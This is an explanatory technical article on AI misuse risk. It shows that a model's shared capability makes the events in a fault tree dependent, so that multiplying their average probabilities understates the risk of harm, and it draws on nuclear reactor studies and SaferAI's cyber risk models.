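# Model capability as a shared cause in fault trees of AI harm

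## Fault trees, independence and what is meant by capability

A fault tree is a diagram that breaks an unwanted event down into the smaller events that could cause it. Engineers assign a probability to each smaller event and combine them to estimate the probability of an accident that is too rare to estimate by counting past cases. Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, dates the method to 1961, when engineers used it on a missile launch control system. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a calculation early in the Apollo project gave an unacceptably low chance of getting astronauts to the Moon and back. The result discouraged NASA from using quantitative risk analysis until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The nuclear industry adopted such methods after the Three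 Mile Island accident in 1979.

People who assess the dangers of AI now use fault trees too, for much the same reason. They want to know how likely a serious harm is and have few past cases to go on. The usual arithmetic treats the events in the tree as independent. A reactor's pump and valve may fail for unrelated reasons, but when an attacker uses one AI model to plan an attack, carry out each step and get past the defences, the model's capability affects nearly every event. This raises the questions of how wrong the resulting estimate is and what an analyst should do instead.

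### Gates, cut sets and event trees

An analyst starts a fault tree by defining the top event, which is the harm whose probability the tree will be used to compute. The definition needs to be precise enough that anyone could tell whether the event had happened. For example, if a cooling system works as long as two of its three pumps run for 12 hours, the top event is that two pumps fail to start or to keep running for that time. Stamatelatos and colleagues remark that analysts get this step wrong surprisingly often.

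Next the analyst lists only the immediate causes. If no water comes out of a tap, the immediate causes are a blocked tap or no water reaching the tap. A burst main down the street may be why no water reaches the tap, but it belongs lower in the tree. The analyst repeats this step for each cause and stops at basic events, to which the analyst assigns a probability and does not break down further.

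Gates connect each event to the events below it. An AND gate means the event happens only if all the events below it happen, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough. A minimal cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event, but would no longer be enough if any one were removed. A tree can have one minimal cut set or, in large industrial models, more than a million.

An event tree runs in the opposite direction to a fault tree, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues explain in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). It begins with an initiating event, such as a pipe break or an attempted attack, and branches forward in time according to whether each later step or defence succeeds or fails. Nuclear analysts use fault trees to calculate the probability at each branch. The initiating event has a frequency per year, which can be any size, while each later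 event has a probability, which cannot exceed one. Multiplying the frequency by the probabilities gives the number of harms per year.

### A small misuse tree

Suppose an attacker wants to steal a company's customer records and has an AI model to help. The figures below are invented.

| Event | Figure |
|---|---|
| Initiating event: someone attempts the theft with the model's help | 50 per year |
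| A: the attacker gets into the company's network | 0.2 |
| B: the attacker finds the records and copies them out | 0.3 |
| S: the misuse classifier, a program that screens requests to the model, fails to stop the attacker | 0.1 |

The theft requires A, B and S, so they sit under an AND gate and form the only minimal cut set. The analyst multiplies 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 to get a probability of 0.006 per attempt. At 50 attempts a year, that gives 0.3 thefts a year, or roughly one every three years. Murray and colleagues use the same quantities in their models of cyberattacks, but they split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, and they add the damage from a successful attack.

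Now the attacker has a second way in. A1 is a deceptive email that an employee falls for (probability 0.2, as before), and A2 is a software flaw that the company has not patched (0.1). Either is enough, so A becomes an OR gate. To find the cut sets, the analyst starts from the top event and repeatedly replaces each gate with its inputs, keeping the inputs of an AND gate on one row and giving each input of an OR gate its own row. Here the procedure ends with two rows, {A1, B, S} and {A2, B, S}, which are the cut sets.

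Their probabilities are 0.006 and 0.003, and the quick method is to add them, which gives 0.009. This slightly overcounts, because both ways in may be open on the same attempt. If all four events are independent, the exact figure is 0.0084. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider the quick sum accurate to within about 10 per cent when the basic events have probabilities below 0.1. Good valves fail rarely enough to meet that condition, but the method suits AI misuse less well, since an able model may carry out some steps more than half the time. With large inputs, the sum can even exceed one.

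### Where independence comes in

The general rule for an AND gate is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

where P(B | A) means the probability of B given that A has happened. For the whole misuse tree it reads P(A) × P(B | A) × P(S | A and B). The analyst who wrote 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 replaced the second and third terms with plain P(B) and P(S). This is legitimate if the events are independent, so that learning of one tells you nothing about the others.

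In this tree, knowing that one step succeeded probably tells you quite a lot about the next. If an attacker got into the network with the model's help, you have some reason to think the model is good at this sort of thing, and 0.3 seems low for the next step. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that with dependent inputs the probability of an AND gate can be "significantly greater" than the product. If B always follows A, the gate's probability is P(A). The only upper bound that holds for every kind of dependence is the probability of the least likely event, which here is 0.1, compared with a product of 0.006.

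Ignoring dependence between events is a less serious mistake at an OR gate than at an AND gate. At an OR gate, the sum P(A) + P(B) is never below the true probability, however the two events depend on each other, so an analyst who adds them will at worst overstate the probability of harm. At an AND gate, ignoring a shared cause that makes all the inputs more likely understates that probability. Fault trees use AND gates to represent layers of protection, so this error makes systems that rely on several defences look safer than they are.

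Event trees can deal with this without assuming independence, provided their branch probabilities are correctly conditioned on earlier events. *Systems Analysis Programs for Hands-On Integrated Reliability Evaluations (SAPHIRE) Version 8* (Smith, Wood and colleagues, 2011) describes each branch probability as the chance that a system fails given the initiating event and everything that happened earlier in the sequence. If those probabilities are right, their product is exact, but they are hard to estimate. An expert who estimates step B has to consider only the attempts that survived step A, which over-represent the abler models, and testing the model on step B alone does not measure the probability for those attempts. If the expert answers with the ordinary 0.3, they have assumed independence without recording it.

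A fault tree's logic does not make its events statistically independent. Jahanian describes a minimal cut set as one whose events are independent and all necessary, but "minimal" implies only that they are all necessary. A, B and S form a minimal cut set whether or not one model's ability drives all three.

Hardware has the problem too. Jahanian calculates a probability of about 0.000045 that a safety system with three sensors, a logic solver, a relay and two identical valves is out of action. About 95 per cent of that comes from a single cut set, the failure of both valves. The probability that each valve is out of action is 0.0066, and squaring this gives the small figure for the pair. If whatever disabled one valve always disabled the other, both would be out of action about 150 times as often. Stamatelatos and colleagues tell analysts to look for cut sets made up of similar components,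 because one manufacturing defect could disable all of them.

Analysts have to look for shared causes themselves, because the software does not do it for them. SAPHIRE, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission developed for reactor risk studies, multiplies the probabilities of the basic events in a cut set under what Smith and colleagues call "assumed statistical independence". Users must model common-cause failures (several components failing from one shared cause) separately. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015) describes a tool that also treats all faults as independent by default, except those the user has placed under a declared common cause. Brissaud and Oliveira (2015), in *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand*, call independence "an intrinsic feature of fault trees", except when one event appears in several places. They used the commercial package GRIF and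 had to add basic events to model two channels of a safety system failing together.

Sources disagree on whether the independence requirement is a defect of fault tree analysis. *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis* (2013) calls it the method's major weak point. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) defends it as a standard assumption, arguing that the gates capture all the dependencies. In support of this defence, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2023), in *Fault tree reliability analysis via squarefree polynomials*, explains that if two events depend on each other, they have a common cause, which the analyst should draw into the tree.

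His example is a small aircraft with two engines and one fuel tank. Each engine's rotor fails with probability 0.4, the tank is empty with probability 0.3, and the aircraft fails if both engines do. An empty tank stops both engines at once, so the fault tree should show it as one shared event, which gives the aircraft a failure probability of 0.412. Treating the engines as independent would mean squaring each engine's failure probability of 0.58, which gives only 0.336.

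The defence works here because the common cause, an empty tank, is an event that either occurs or doesn't, so it can be added to the tree as another box with a probability. A model's ability can't be added this way because it isn't an event.

### Capability, propensity, access and elicitation

A model's capability level, written θ, is a number for how able the model is when used with its tools and prompting. Researchers can't observe θ directly, so they infer it from test results, much as examiners infer a student's grasp of algebra from a set of answers. A single number is a simplification, since a model may write excellent deceptive emails but be poor at finding its way around a network. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, add that a score on one benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) probably reflects several capabilities.

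Propensity is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. Two models may be equally able to write an intrusion tool, but one may refuse nine requests in ten. In a misuse tree, such refusals count as a safeguard. In a tree about an AI agent that leaves its authorised scope with no attacker involved, propensity partly determines how often the initiating event happens. Confusing propensity with capability seriously distorts the estimates. If a model fails a hacking test because it declined to try, an analyst who reads the score as low ability will set A and B too low, and may then count the refusals a second time as a safeguard.

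Access is who can use the model and under what restrictions. When a model goes from fifty vetted testers to general sale, its θ stays the same, but the number of people who might misuse it changes, and so does the figure of 50 attempts a year in the table.

Elicitation is how well the tools and prompts around a model bring out its ability. The same model may do much better when it can run code, read the error messages and try again. Because θ describes the model as used, better elicitation raises θ without any retraining. The same model can therefore have a different θ in a laboratory's test than in an attacker's set-up. If the attacker has better tools, the θ measured in the test is too low to use in the fault tree.

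### A condition that shifts probabilities

Touzet and colleagues write that capabilities are "sources of risks, not risks themselves", and fault tree analysts have made a similar distinction for decades. In an example from Stamatelatos and colleagues, a drawbridge opens at the wrong moment because its operator gave the wrong command. The bridge has not failed, because it opened on command as it should, but something has gone wrong in the system that includes both bridge and operator. Likewise, a model that writes working attack code on request has not broken, and a more capable model is one that works better.

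Fault trees can represent a condition that matters without being a failure. An INHIBIT gate lets an input event through only when an enabling condition holds, such as the weather being below freezing. Jahanian notes that analysts often give such a condition a fixed probability, for example the proportion of time for which it holds. But the condition either holds or doesn't, whereas capability comes in degrees and raises or lowers the probabilities of other events. The chance of getting into the network might be 0.05 with a weak model and 0.35 with a strong one. Each of these is a capability-conditioned probability, p(θ), the probability of a basic event at a stated capability level. If the analyst thinks the two models are equally likely to be in use, the marginal probability is the average of the two values, which is the 0.2 in the table.

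An analyst can account for a shared cause by fixing its value before multiplying probabilities. *Modelling complexity in system safety* (2025) does this for two fault trees that have components in common. Its procedure goes through each combination of "failed" and "working" states for the shared components and computes both trees for each combination. Within each case the two top events are independent, provided that the analyst has fixed every source of dependence. The corresponding property for an AI tree is conditional independence, which means that once θ is known, learning that A happened doesn't change the probability of B or S. An analyst who knew θ and was confident that nothing else linked the events could then justifiably multiply p(θ) for A, B and S. The 0.006 above came from multiplying the three averages instead.

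## Why a shared capability parent breaks independence, and by how much

The analyst gets the right answer for the misuse tree by multiplying the event probabilities for each model first, then averaging the results across models. The example has two models, one weak and one strong, each equally likely to be in use. The table below keeps their chances of getting into the network and adds invented figures for the other two events.

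| Event | Weak model | Strong model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the attacker gets into the network | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| B: the attacker finds the records and copies them out | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| S: the misuse classifier fails to stop the attacker | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| All three | 0.00025 | 0.02625 | 0.01325 |

The three averages are the figures the analyst used before, and their product is 0.006. Multiplying down the weak and strong columns separately and averaging the two results gives 0.01325, a little over twice as much. At 50 attempts a year, that means about two thefts every three years instead of one.

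Statisticians draw this situation as a diagram with an arrow from capability to each event it affects, and they call capability the parent of those events. At any one capability level A, B and S are independent. They become dependent when the analyst averages over levels. For n events that are independent given θ,

P(all n events) = E[p₁(θ) × p₂(θ) × … × pₙ(θ)],

where E means the average over the possible values of θ, weighted by how likely each value is. The usual fault tree calculation computes E[p₁(θ)] × E[p₂(θ)] × … × E[pₙ(θ)] instead, and the average of a product is generally different from the product of the averages.

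### The covariance of two events

The covariance of A and B is the amount by which P(A and B) exceeds P(A) × P(B), so for independent events it is zero. Writing each term as an average over θ gives

Cov(A, B) = E[p_A(θ) × p_B(θ)] − E[p_A(θ)] × E[p_B(θ)].

The right-hand side is the covariance of p_A(θ) and p_B(θ), so all the dependence between the events comes from their probabilities moving together as capability varies. In the example, P(A and B) is 0.09 and the product of the averages is 0.06, which leaves a covariance of 0.03. The table gives the same result. The strong model is 0.15 above average on A and 0.2 above average on B, and the weak model is below average by the same amounts, so the covariance is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03. An attacker who has got into the network finds the records 45 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent if the events were independent.

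If both probabilities rise with capability, or at least never fall, the covariance can't be negative. This is Chebyshev's association inequality, and the proof is short. Draw two capability levels at random, θ and θ′, independently of each other. Whichever is higher has a p_A at least as high as the other's, and a p_B at least as high too. So the two differences in

[p_A(θ) − p_A(θ′)] × [p_B(θ) − p_B(θ′)]

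never have opposite signs, and their product is never negative. Its average can't be negative either, and if you multiply out the brackets you find that the average is exactly twice the covariance.

The result extends to any number of events. The product of several rising probabilities also rises with capability, so the analyst can add events one at a time and apply the inequality each time. Multiplying averages across an AND gate can therefore only understate the risk, as long as no event becomes less likely as capability rises. A safeguard's failure might become less likely, for example, if better models also improved the safeguard.

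### Five steps and two levels of capability

The inequality gives the direction of the error but not its size. To see how large it can get, suppose an attack needs five steps, and each step succeeds with probability 0.1 if the model is weak and 0.7 if it is strong. If the model is equally likely to be weak or strong, each step succeeds with marginal probability 0.4.

| Steps required | Product of the averages | True probability | Ratio |
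|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.064 | 0.172 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 0.026 | 0.120 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.084 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.014 | 135 |

For five steps, the true probability is the average of 0.1⁵ and 0.7⁵, or 0.084, while multiplying the marginals gives 0.4⁵, or 0.010. Nearly all of the 0.084 comes from the strong model, because the weak one succeeds at all five steps once in 100,000 attempts.

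The error grows with each step. The correlation between any two steps is only 0.375, where 1 means they always succeed or fail together. Someone who checked the steps in pairs might reasonably judge the dependence mild and still be wrong by a factor of eight over the whole attack. After the first few steps, each further step multiplies the ratio by about 1.75 (0.7 divided by 0.4), because almost every attempt still going involves the strong model. The next step of such an attempt succeeds with probability 0.7, while the standard calculation keeps multiplying by 0.4.

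Assuming independence also exaggerates the value of extra defences. Suppose the defender adds a sixth obstacle, which the attacker again overcomes with probability 0.1 or 0.7 depending on the model. The risk falls from 0.084 to 0.059, a reduction of 30 per cent, because nearly all the attackers who reach the sixth obstacle have the strong model. An analyst who assumes independence would calculate a reduction of 60 per cent.

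At an OR gate, by contrast, assuming independence overstates the probability. Suppose the same five events are alternative routes for an attacker, who needs only one to work. Independence gives a probability of 1 − 0.6⁵, or 0.92, but the true figure is 0.70. With the strong model at least one route almost always works, but with the weak model all five fail together 59 per cent of the time, so having five routes helps the attacker less than independence implies.

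Real fault trees contain both AND and OR gates. The errors from assuming independence can offset each other, but an analyst can't count on this, especially for rare harms. Suppose an attack has two phases and the attacker has two ways of completing each, all with the same success probabilities of 0.1 and 0.7. Assuming independence throughout gives 0.41, close to the true value of 0.43. If both probabilities are a hundred times lower (0.001 and 0.007), the OR gates are almost exactly right under independence, because two unlikely routes rarely both succeed, but the AND gate still understates the probability by a factor of nearly 1.6.

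### What the expert was asked

The error comes from multiplying marginal probabilities. Multiplying probabilities that are each conditional on all the earlier steps, as in a correct event tree, still gives the exact joint probability.

In the five-step example, the first of these probabilities is 0.4. Attempts with the strong model pass step one seven times as often as attempts with the weak model, so the probability that a passing attempt used the strong model is 0.875. The chance of success at step two is then 0.875 × 0.7 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.625. After two successes, the probability that the model is the strong one rises to 0.98, and the chance of success at step three is 0.688. The chances at steps four and five are 0.698 and just under 0.700. The product of the five step probabilities is 0.084.

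The wording of the question put to the expert therefore matters a good deal. Here are the answers that a perfectly informed expert would give to four versions of it:

| Question about each step | Answers | Product |
|---|---|---|
| How often does it succeed, over all attempts? | 0.4 each time | 0.010 |
| How often does it succeed if the step just before it did? | 0.4, then 0.625 each time | 0.061 |
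| How often does it succeed if every earlier step did? | 0.4, 0.625, 0.688, 0.698, 0.700 | 0.084 |
| How often does it succeed with the strong model? | 0.7 each time | 0.168 |

Asking only about the previous step comes fairly close to the right answer. Asking about a capable attacker, which is probably what many experts already have in mind, gives a figure that is correct for that attacker but twice the correct average.

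Before correcting for dependence, an analyst who uses someone else's step probabilities needs to check whether they are already conditional on earlier success. If they are, multiplying their product by another factor of eight would turn a correct 0.084 into 0.69.

### Where the spread in capability comes from

This dependence would vanish if the analyst knew θ exactly, because there would be only one level to average over. Its size depends on how widely θ is spread, which can happen because the analyst is unsure how capable a particular model is, because attackers use a mix of models, or because capability changes during the period the estimate covers.

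Suppose there are ten attempts at the five-step attack. If each attacker is equally likely to have the weak model or the strong one, the chance of at least one success is 58 per cent. If all ten attackers use the same model, and the analyst thinks it equally likely to be weak or strong, the chance is 42 per cent. In both cases the average probability of success per attempt is 0.084 and the expected number of successes is 0.84. But when the attackers share a model, the successes bunch together, because there will almost certainly be none if the model is weak and probably one or two if it is strong.

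Better testing narrows the analyst's uncertainty about one model's capability, and perfect testing would remove it. When attempts involve a mix of models, some variation remains however well each model is tested, because the models differ in capability. The analyst then has to calculate the tree separately for each model and weight each result by the share of attempts that involve that model.

A mix of models causes dependence only because each attacker uses the same model for every step. If attackers picked a model at random for each step, every step would succeed with probability 0.4 regardless of earlier outcomes, and 0.010 would be the right answer.

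A change of model during the year can be treated as a mix of the two models, each weighted by its share of attempts. If a strong model replaces a weak one in the middle of the year and attempts come at a steady rate, the average for the year is again 0.084. If four-fifths of the attempts come after the strong model appears, the average rises to 0.13. Shares of the year can be used as weights only if attempts are evenly spread.

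### A formula for small probabilities

The arithmetic is easy with only two levels, but capability usually varies continuously. A simple formula covers this case when the steps have small probabilities.

Suppose that a rise in capability multiplies the probability of every step by the same factor, so that whatever doubles one doubles them all. Suppose also that the logarithm of this factor follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation s. The probability of step i is then

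pᵢ(θ) = cᵢ × exp(sZ),

where cᵢ is the step's median probability and Z is a standard normal variable that stands for capability. The average of exp(kZ) is exp(k²/2) for any number k. Each step's average is therefore cᵢ × exp(s²/2), and multiplying n of these averages gives c₁ × … × cₙ × exp(ns²/2). The true probability is the average of c₁ × … × cₙ × exp(nsZ), which is c₁ × … × cₙ × exp(n²s²/2). Dividing the true value by the product of the averages leaves

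ratio = exp(n(n − 1)s²/2).

Each pair of steps contributes a factor of exp(s²), and n steps make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Five steps make ten pairs, so assuming independence causes a much larger error for long attack paths than for short ones.

If a model one standard deviation above the median doubles the chance of each step, s is about 0.69. The ratio is then 1.6 for two steps, 4.2 for three and 122 for five. Halving s cuts the five-step ratio to 3.3, so a modest disagreement about the spread of capability can change the result more than any other input.

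Capability can affect some steps more than others. If step i has log standard deviation sᵢ, each pair of steps i and j contributes a factor of exp(sᵢsⱼ) instead of exp(s²). A step that capability doesn't affect has sᵢ = 0 and doesn't change the ratio.

The formula fails when the probabilities are large, because nothing in it stops pᵢ(θ) from going above 1. In the two-level example, the logarithms of 0.1 and 0.7 each lie 0.97 from their midpoint, so s is 0.97. The formula then gives a ratio of about 13,000, but the true ratio is 8.2. Multiplying 0.010 by 13,000 gives a probability of more than 130.

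The formula can fail because most of its average comes from capability levels far above the median, around ns standard deviations, where the probability of a step with average probability m rises to about m × exp((n − ½)s²). The formula is reliable only if that probability is well below 1. With five steps and s at 0.69, the multiplier is 8.7. A step with an average probability of 0.01 then rises to 0.087, and the formula holds, but a step with an average of 0.2 rises to 1.7, which is impossible for a probability.

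An AND gate can't be more likely than its least likely input, which limits the error. If each of n steps has average probability m, the true probability is at most 1/mⁿ⁻¹ times the estimate that assumes independence. For five steps at 0.4, the estimate of 0.010 can therefore be too low by a factor of at most 39, whatever the form of dependence. For five steps at 0.01, the limit is 100 million. The relative error can be much larger when steps are hard, and its limit falls as models improve and the steps get easier.

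### State-of-knowledge correlation in reactor studies

Nuclear analysts have dealt with the same mathematics for more than forty years. Apostolakis and Kaplan described the problem, now called state-of-knowledge correlation, in *Pitfalls in risk calculations* (1981). The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, explains it in its guidance document NUREG-1855 (2017).

The correlation comes from how engineers estimate failure rates. They rarely have enough records to give each valve its own rate, so they pool the records of all similar valves and use one estimate for all of them. If the true rate is higher than the estimate, it is higher for every valve in the group. The unknown failure rate corresponds to θ, and averaging over it makes the valves' failures dependent from the analyst's point of view, even if the valves fail for separate reasons.

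The NRC gives the example of a system that fails only if two motor-operated valves both fail to open. Both valves have the same unknown failure probability X, which averages 0.0015. The probability that both fail is the average of X², which is 6.0 in a million. That is 2.7 times the 2.3 in a million obtained by squaring the average of X. The difference between the two figures is the variance of X, which is the covariance result above when both events have the same probability.

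Ignoring the correlation also makes the answer look far more certain than it is. In the same example, it understates the variance of the system's failure probability by a factor of about 50. Similarly, the five-step attack has an average probability of 0.084, but its probability for any given model is either 0.168 or practically zero.

Understating the average can also affect which cut sets are included in the final figure. Large reactor models have so many cut sets that the software discards those below a cutoff frequency. The NRC warns that if the software calculates those frequencies by multiplying averages, it may discard cut sets it should have kept. An analyst of AI harm who drops long attack paths because they look negligible could easily make the same mistake, because the understatement is greatest for long paths.

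The standard remedy is a Monte Carlo simulation, which recalculates the tree thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs. On each run, the program draws one failure rate and uses it for every valve in the group of similar valves. Drawing a separate rate for each valve would bring back the independence error. In an AI tree, the program would likewise draw θ once per run and use it to calculate every pᵢ(θ).

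Common-cause failure is a separate source of dependence. If one maintenance error disables two valves, their failures are dependent even when both failure rates are known exactly. The NRC tells analysts to include both effects, because accounting for one doesn't account for the other. A shared θ covers only the dependence that would disappear if θ were known.

*A Sensitivity Analysis of Interfacing Systems LOCA Frequency* (Kim, Park and Jang, 2014), a South Korean study, reports the largest published effect in this literature. It examines an accident in which high-pressure coolant from the reactor bursts into pipes built for low pressure because the valves between them have failed. In the most likely route to this accident, two motor-operated valves rupture and a relief valve fails to open. Including the correlation raised the frequency from 1.77 to 506 in a billion per year, a factor of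 286.

The ratio formula reproduces this number. Kim and colleagues gave the rupture rate a lognormal distribution (its logarithm follows a bell curve) with an error factor of 50, meaning the 95th percentile is 50 times the median. This corresponds to s = 2.38, and for two events the formula gives exp(2.38²), or about 286.

However, the factor of 286 is weak evidence about real valves. Kim and colleagues assumed the error factor of 50, and they blame it for the size of the result. The assumed distribution also has an implausible upper end. Its average rupture rate is about one per valve every 1,800 years, but it is so wide that roughly two-thirds of the average of X² comes from rates above one rupture per valve per year, which have a probability of about seven in a million. The same weakness made the formula fail for the five-step attack.

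When Kim and colleagues switched to American industry data, the factor fell to 4.33. Those data had an error factor of 18.8 and were modelled with a gamma distribution, which has a thinner upper tail than the lognormal. The narrower spread explains only part of the fall, because a lognormal with the same error factor would still have given about 24. The rest comes from the shape of the distribution. An AI analyst who is unsure about θ should expect the same sensitivity. The answer for a long attack path depends heavily on how much probability is assigned to models much more capable than expected, and tests provide the least information about that part of the distribution.

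The effect is usually small across a whole reactor. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) surveyed several plant models, and its *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008) puts the typical increase in core damage frequency at less than 10 per cent. Choi (2017), in *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification*, gives two reasons. Many different kinds of failure contribute to core damage, so cut sets with shared data make up only a small part of the total. Plants also increasingly collect their own data on particular components, so fewer components share one estimate.

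That part has to be smaller when the spread is wider. EPRI calculated the share of total risk that can come from cut sets with two correlated events before the total rises by 10 per cent. The share is about 18 per cent with an error factor of 3 and about 2 per cent with an error factor of 10. For cut sets with three correlated events, it is about 3 per cent even with an error factor of 3.

Choi's first reason doesn't carry over to AI misuse, because in the tree for the stolen records, the cut sets that depend on the model's capability make up 100 per cent of the risk. The second reason carries over in part. If a laboratory tests one model thoroughly on each step separately, it will know each step's probability fairly well for that model, which leaves little shared uncertainty across the steps. But separate tests don't remove the dependence that comes from a mix of models in use, and nobody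 can run them on a model that hasn't been built.

EPRI lets reactor analysts multiply averages when the cut sets that matter contain no events with shared data, a shortcut that AI analysts mostly lack. It adds that the effect of shared data can be much larger when analysts estimate how much a change to the plant alters the risk, because the answer may depend on only the few cut sets where the correlation is strong. AI analysts often want this kind of estimate, such as how much risk a new model adds or a new safeguard removes.

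Even the nuclear industry doesn't apply the correction automatically. Kim and colleagues reported in 2014 that Korean risk studies had not yet adopted it. In *A Methodology for ISLOCA Initiating Event Frequency Evaluation* (2026), Kim, Park and colleagues had to add it by hand as a set of multipliers, because ordinary fault tree calculations with single-number inputs leave it out. The NRC observes that working out whether the correlation matters can take as much effort as including it. For an AI tree in which every path runs through the same model, including it is the easier choice.

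## How published AI risk models treat the dependence

Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum published an early fault tree for AI in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (2016). The tree's top event is a global catastrophe after an AI repeatedly improves itself until it far surpasses human intelligence. They took the structure from the existing literature and offered it as a foundation for later estimates. Capability is an event in such a tree, because the AI either becomes superintelligent or doesn't. This suits a scenario that depends on one threshold, but works less well for the misuse of today's models.

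Later work treats capability as a matter of degree and measures it with benchmarks. Malcolm Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, began in March 2025 with a study that mapped one benchmark to one risk factor. With a single factor there is nothing to multiply, so dependence didn't arise until that December, when *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extended the mapping to whole attacks.

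### SaferAI's nine cyber models

The nine models cover attacks ranging from an amateur sending fraudulent emails to a state stealing missile designs. Each multiplies the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, probability of success and damage to give an expected loss in dollars per year.

Murray and colleagues break each attempt into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics, such as Initial Access (getting into the network) and Lateral Movement (spreading from one machine to others). The attacker has to succeed at every tactic in the model, so the tactics are in effect inputs to an AND gate. A detailed tree for one network would have needed data that hardly exist at that level of detail, and far more conditional probabilities than experts could supply.

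Each model is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the variables that depend on it. The top variables are scores on two benchmarks, Cybench (hacking-competition puzzles) and BountyBench (real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them). Murray and colleagues rank the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty and express a score as the hardest task that the AI can solve. Each factor in the model depends on one of the two scores.

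For tactic i, the expert estimates

P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, B),

where sᵢ is success at that tactic, sᵢ₋₁ is success at the previous one and B is the benchmark score. This is nearly a capability-conditioned probability, with B standing in for θ.

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom gave estimates for one of the nine models, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. They took part in a Delphi study, in which experts estimate separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. For each factor and each of five benchmark tasks, an expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. With ten factors, each expert had to give 50 such sets of numbers in each of the two rounds.

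For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer in the role of five experts. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values. A Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates.

### Results by factor and tactic

Murray and colleagues compare a baseline in which AI gives attackers no real help with the best AI available in October 2025 and with an AI that can solve every task in both benchmarks. In seven of the nine models, the 2025 AI raises expected losses above the baseline, with the largest increase in the amateur email scam. Losses are generally higher still with the AI that can solve every task.

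No single factor accounts for the increase across the nine models. The number of attempts per attacker is never the largest contributor, and the simulated experts gave the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure as reasons. The tactics that contribute most to the rise in attack success are Execution (running malicious code), Impact (doing the damage, such as encrypting files), Initial Access, Lateral Movement and Privilege Escalation (gaining wider permissions). Their contributions vary between models, and in some the estimated probability of Initial Access falls.

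These contributions come from a formula that calculates total harm by multiplying the factors' averages. It therefore leaves out any harm that arises because several factors are high at once, which grows when the factors share a cause.

In the models of state espionage and of ransomware against large companies, expected losses fall when attackers use the 2025 AI. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Their ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowered the averages for reasons unrelated to AI. Several small reductions multiplied into a large one. An estimator's habits can therefore shift many factors together, just as capability does.

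The simulated and human experts also gave different answers on the one model that both groups estimated. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human figures on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. The human experts' estimates gave an increase in total risk that was in places more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues suggest using the numbers to compare and prioritise risks, and advise against using the exact values for decisions.

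### Do benchmark scores capture the correlation?

Murray and colleagues write that conditioning on benchmarks "helps capture conditional dependencies across steps". This is true of steps that depend on the same uncertain score. The simulation correctly treats the score as a shared cause by drawing it first and using it for all of those steps, so they all have high probabilities in a run with a capable AI. The numbers of attackers and attempts also depend on the scores, so they can rise in the same run.

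Murray and colleagues generally use Cybench scores for factors that involve cryptography or creative use of tools, and BountyBench scores for those that involve exploiting flaws in working software. In the ransomware model, the experts discussed Initial Access in terms of BountyBench tasks and Lateral Movement in terms of Cybench tasks. The description of the network includes no link between the two scores. If an analyst is unsure of both and enters a separate distribution for each, the simulation will often combine a high score on one with a low score on the other, even though few real models are likely to have that combination.

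To see roughly how much this matters, suppose two steps of the five-step attack depend on one benchmark and three on the other. As before, each step succeeds with probability 0.1 with a weak AI and 0.7 with a strong one.

| How the simulation draws capability | Probability of a successful attack |
|---|---|
| Separately for each step | 0.010 |
| Once per benchmark, with no link between the two | 0.043 |
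| Once for the whole attack | 0.084 |

The middle figure is the product of the true probability for two steps (0.25) and the true probability for three (0.172). Using two unlinked scores captures much of the dependence but still gives only half the correct probability.

The missing link between the two scores does not affect the published results, because Murray and colleagues fix both scores. In most of the models, the 2025 setting assumes an AI that can solve both a Cybench puzzle that took the fastest human team 43 minutes and the 14th easiest of 47 BountyBench tasks. The results therefore estimate only how large losses would be if every attacker had unrestricted use of an AI at exactly that level.

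Murray and colleagues suggest that users of the network could enter a distribution of scores to represent either uncertainty about an AI's capability or a mix of AIs in use. The missing link between the two scores would matter in both cases. An analyst could add it by making one score depend on the other, or by making both depend on a single capability variable. Murray and colleagues mention unobserved factors of this kind as future work, but their purpose is to let several benchmarks inform one risk factor without asking experts about every combination of scores.

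Holding a score constant also doesn't quite hold capability constant. The best BountyBench result that Murray and colleagues had came from OpenAI's Codex tool running the o3 model, which solved five tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. To turn this into a single level, they added the ranks to get 113, then found how many tasks, starting from the easiest, they could include before the ranks added up to more than 113. The answer was 14, so the network treats the AI as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of those and three much harder ones. Two AIs with the same recorded level could easily differ in ways that affect several steps of an attack.

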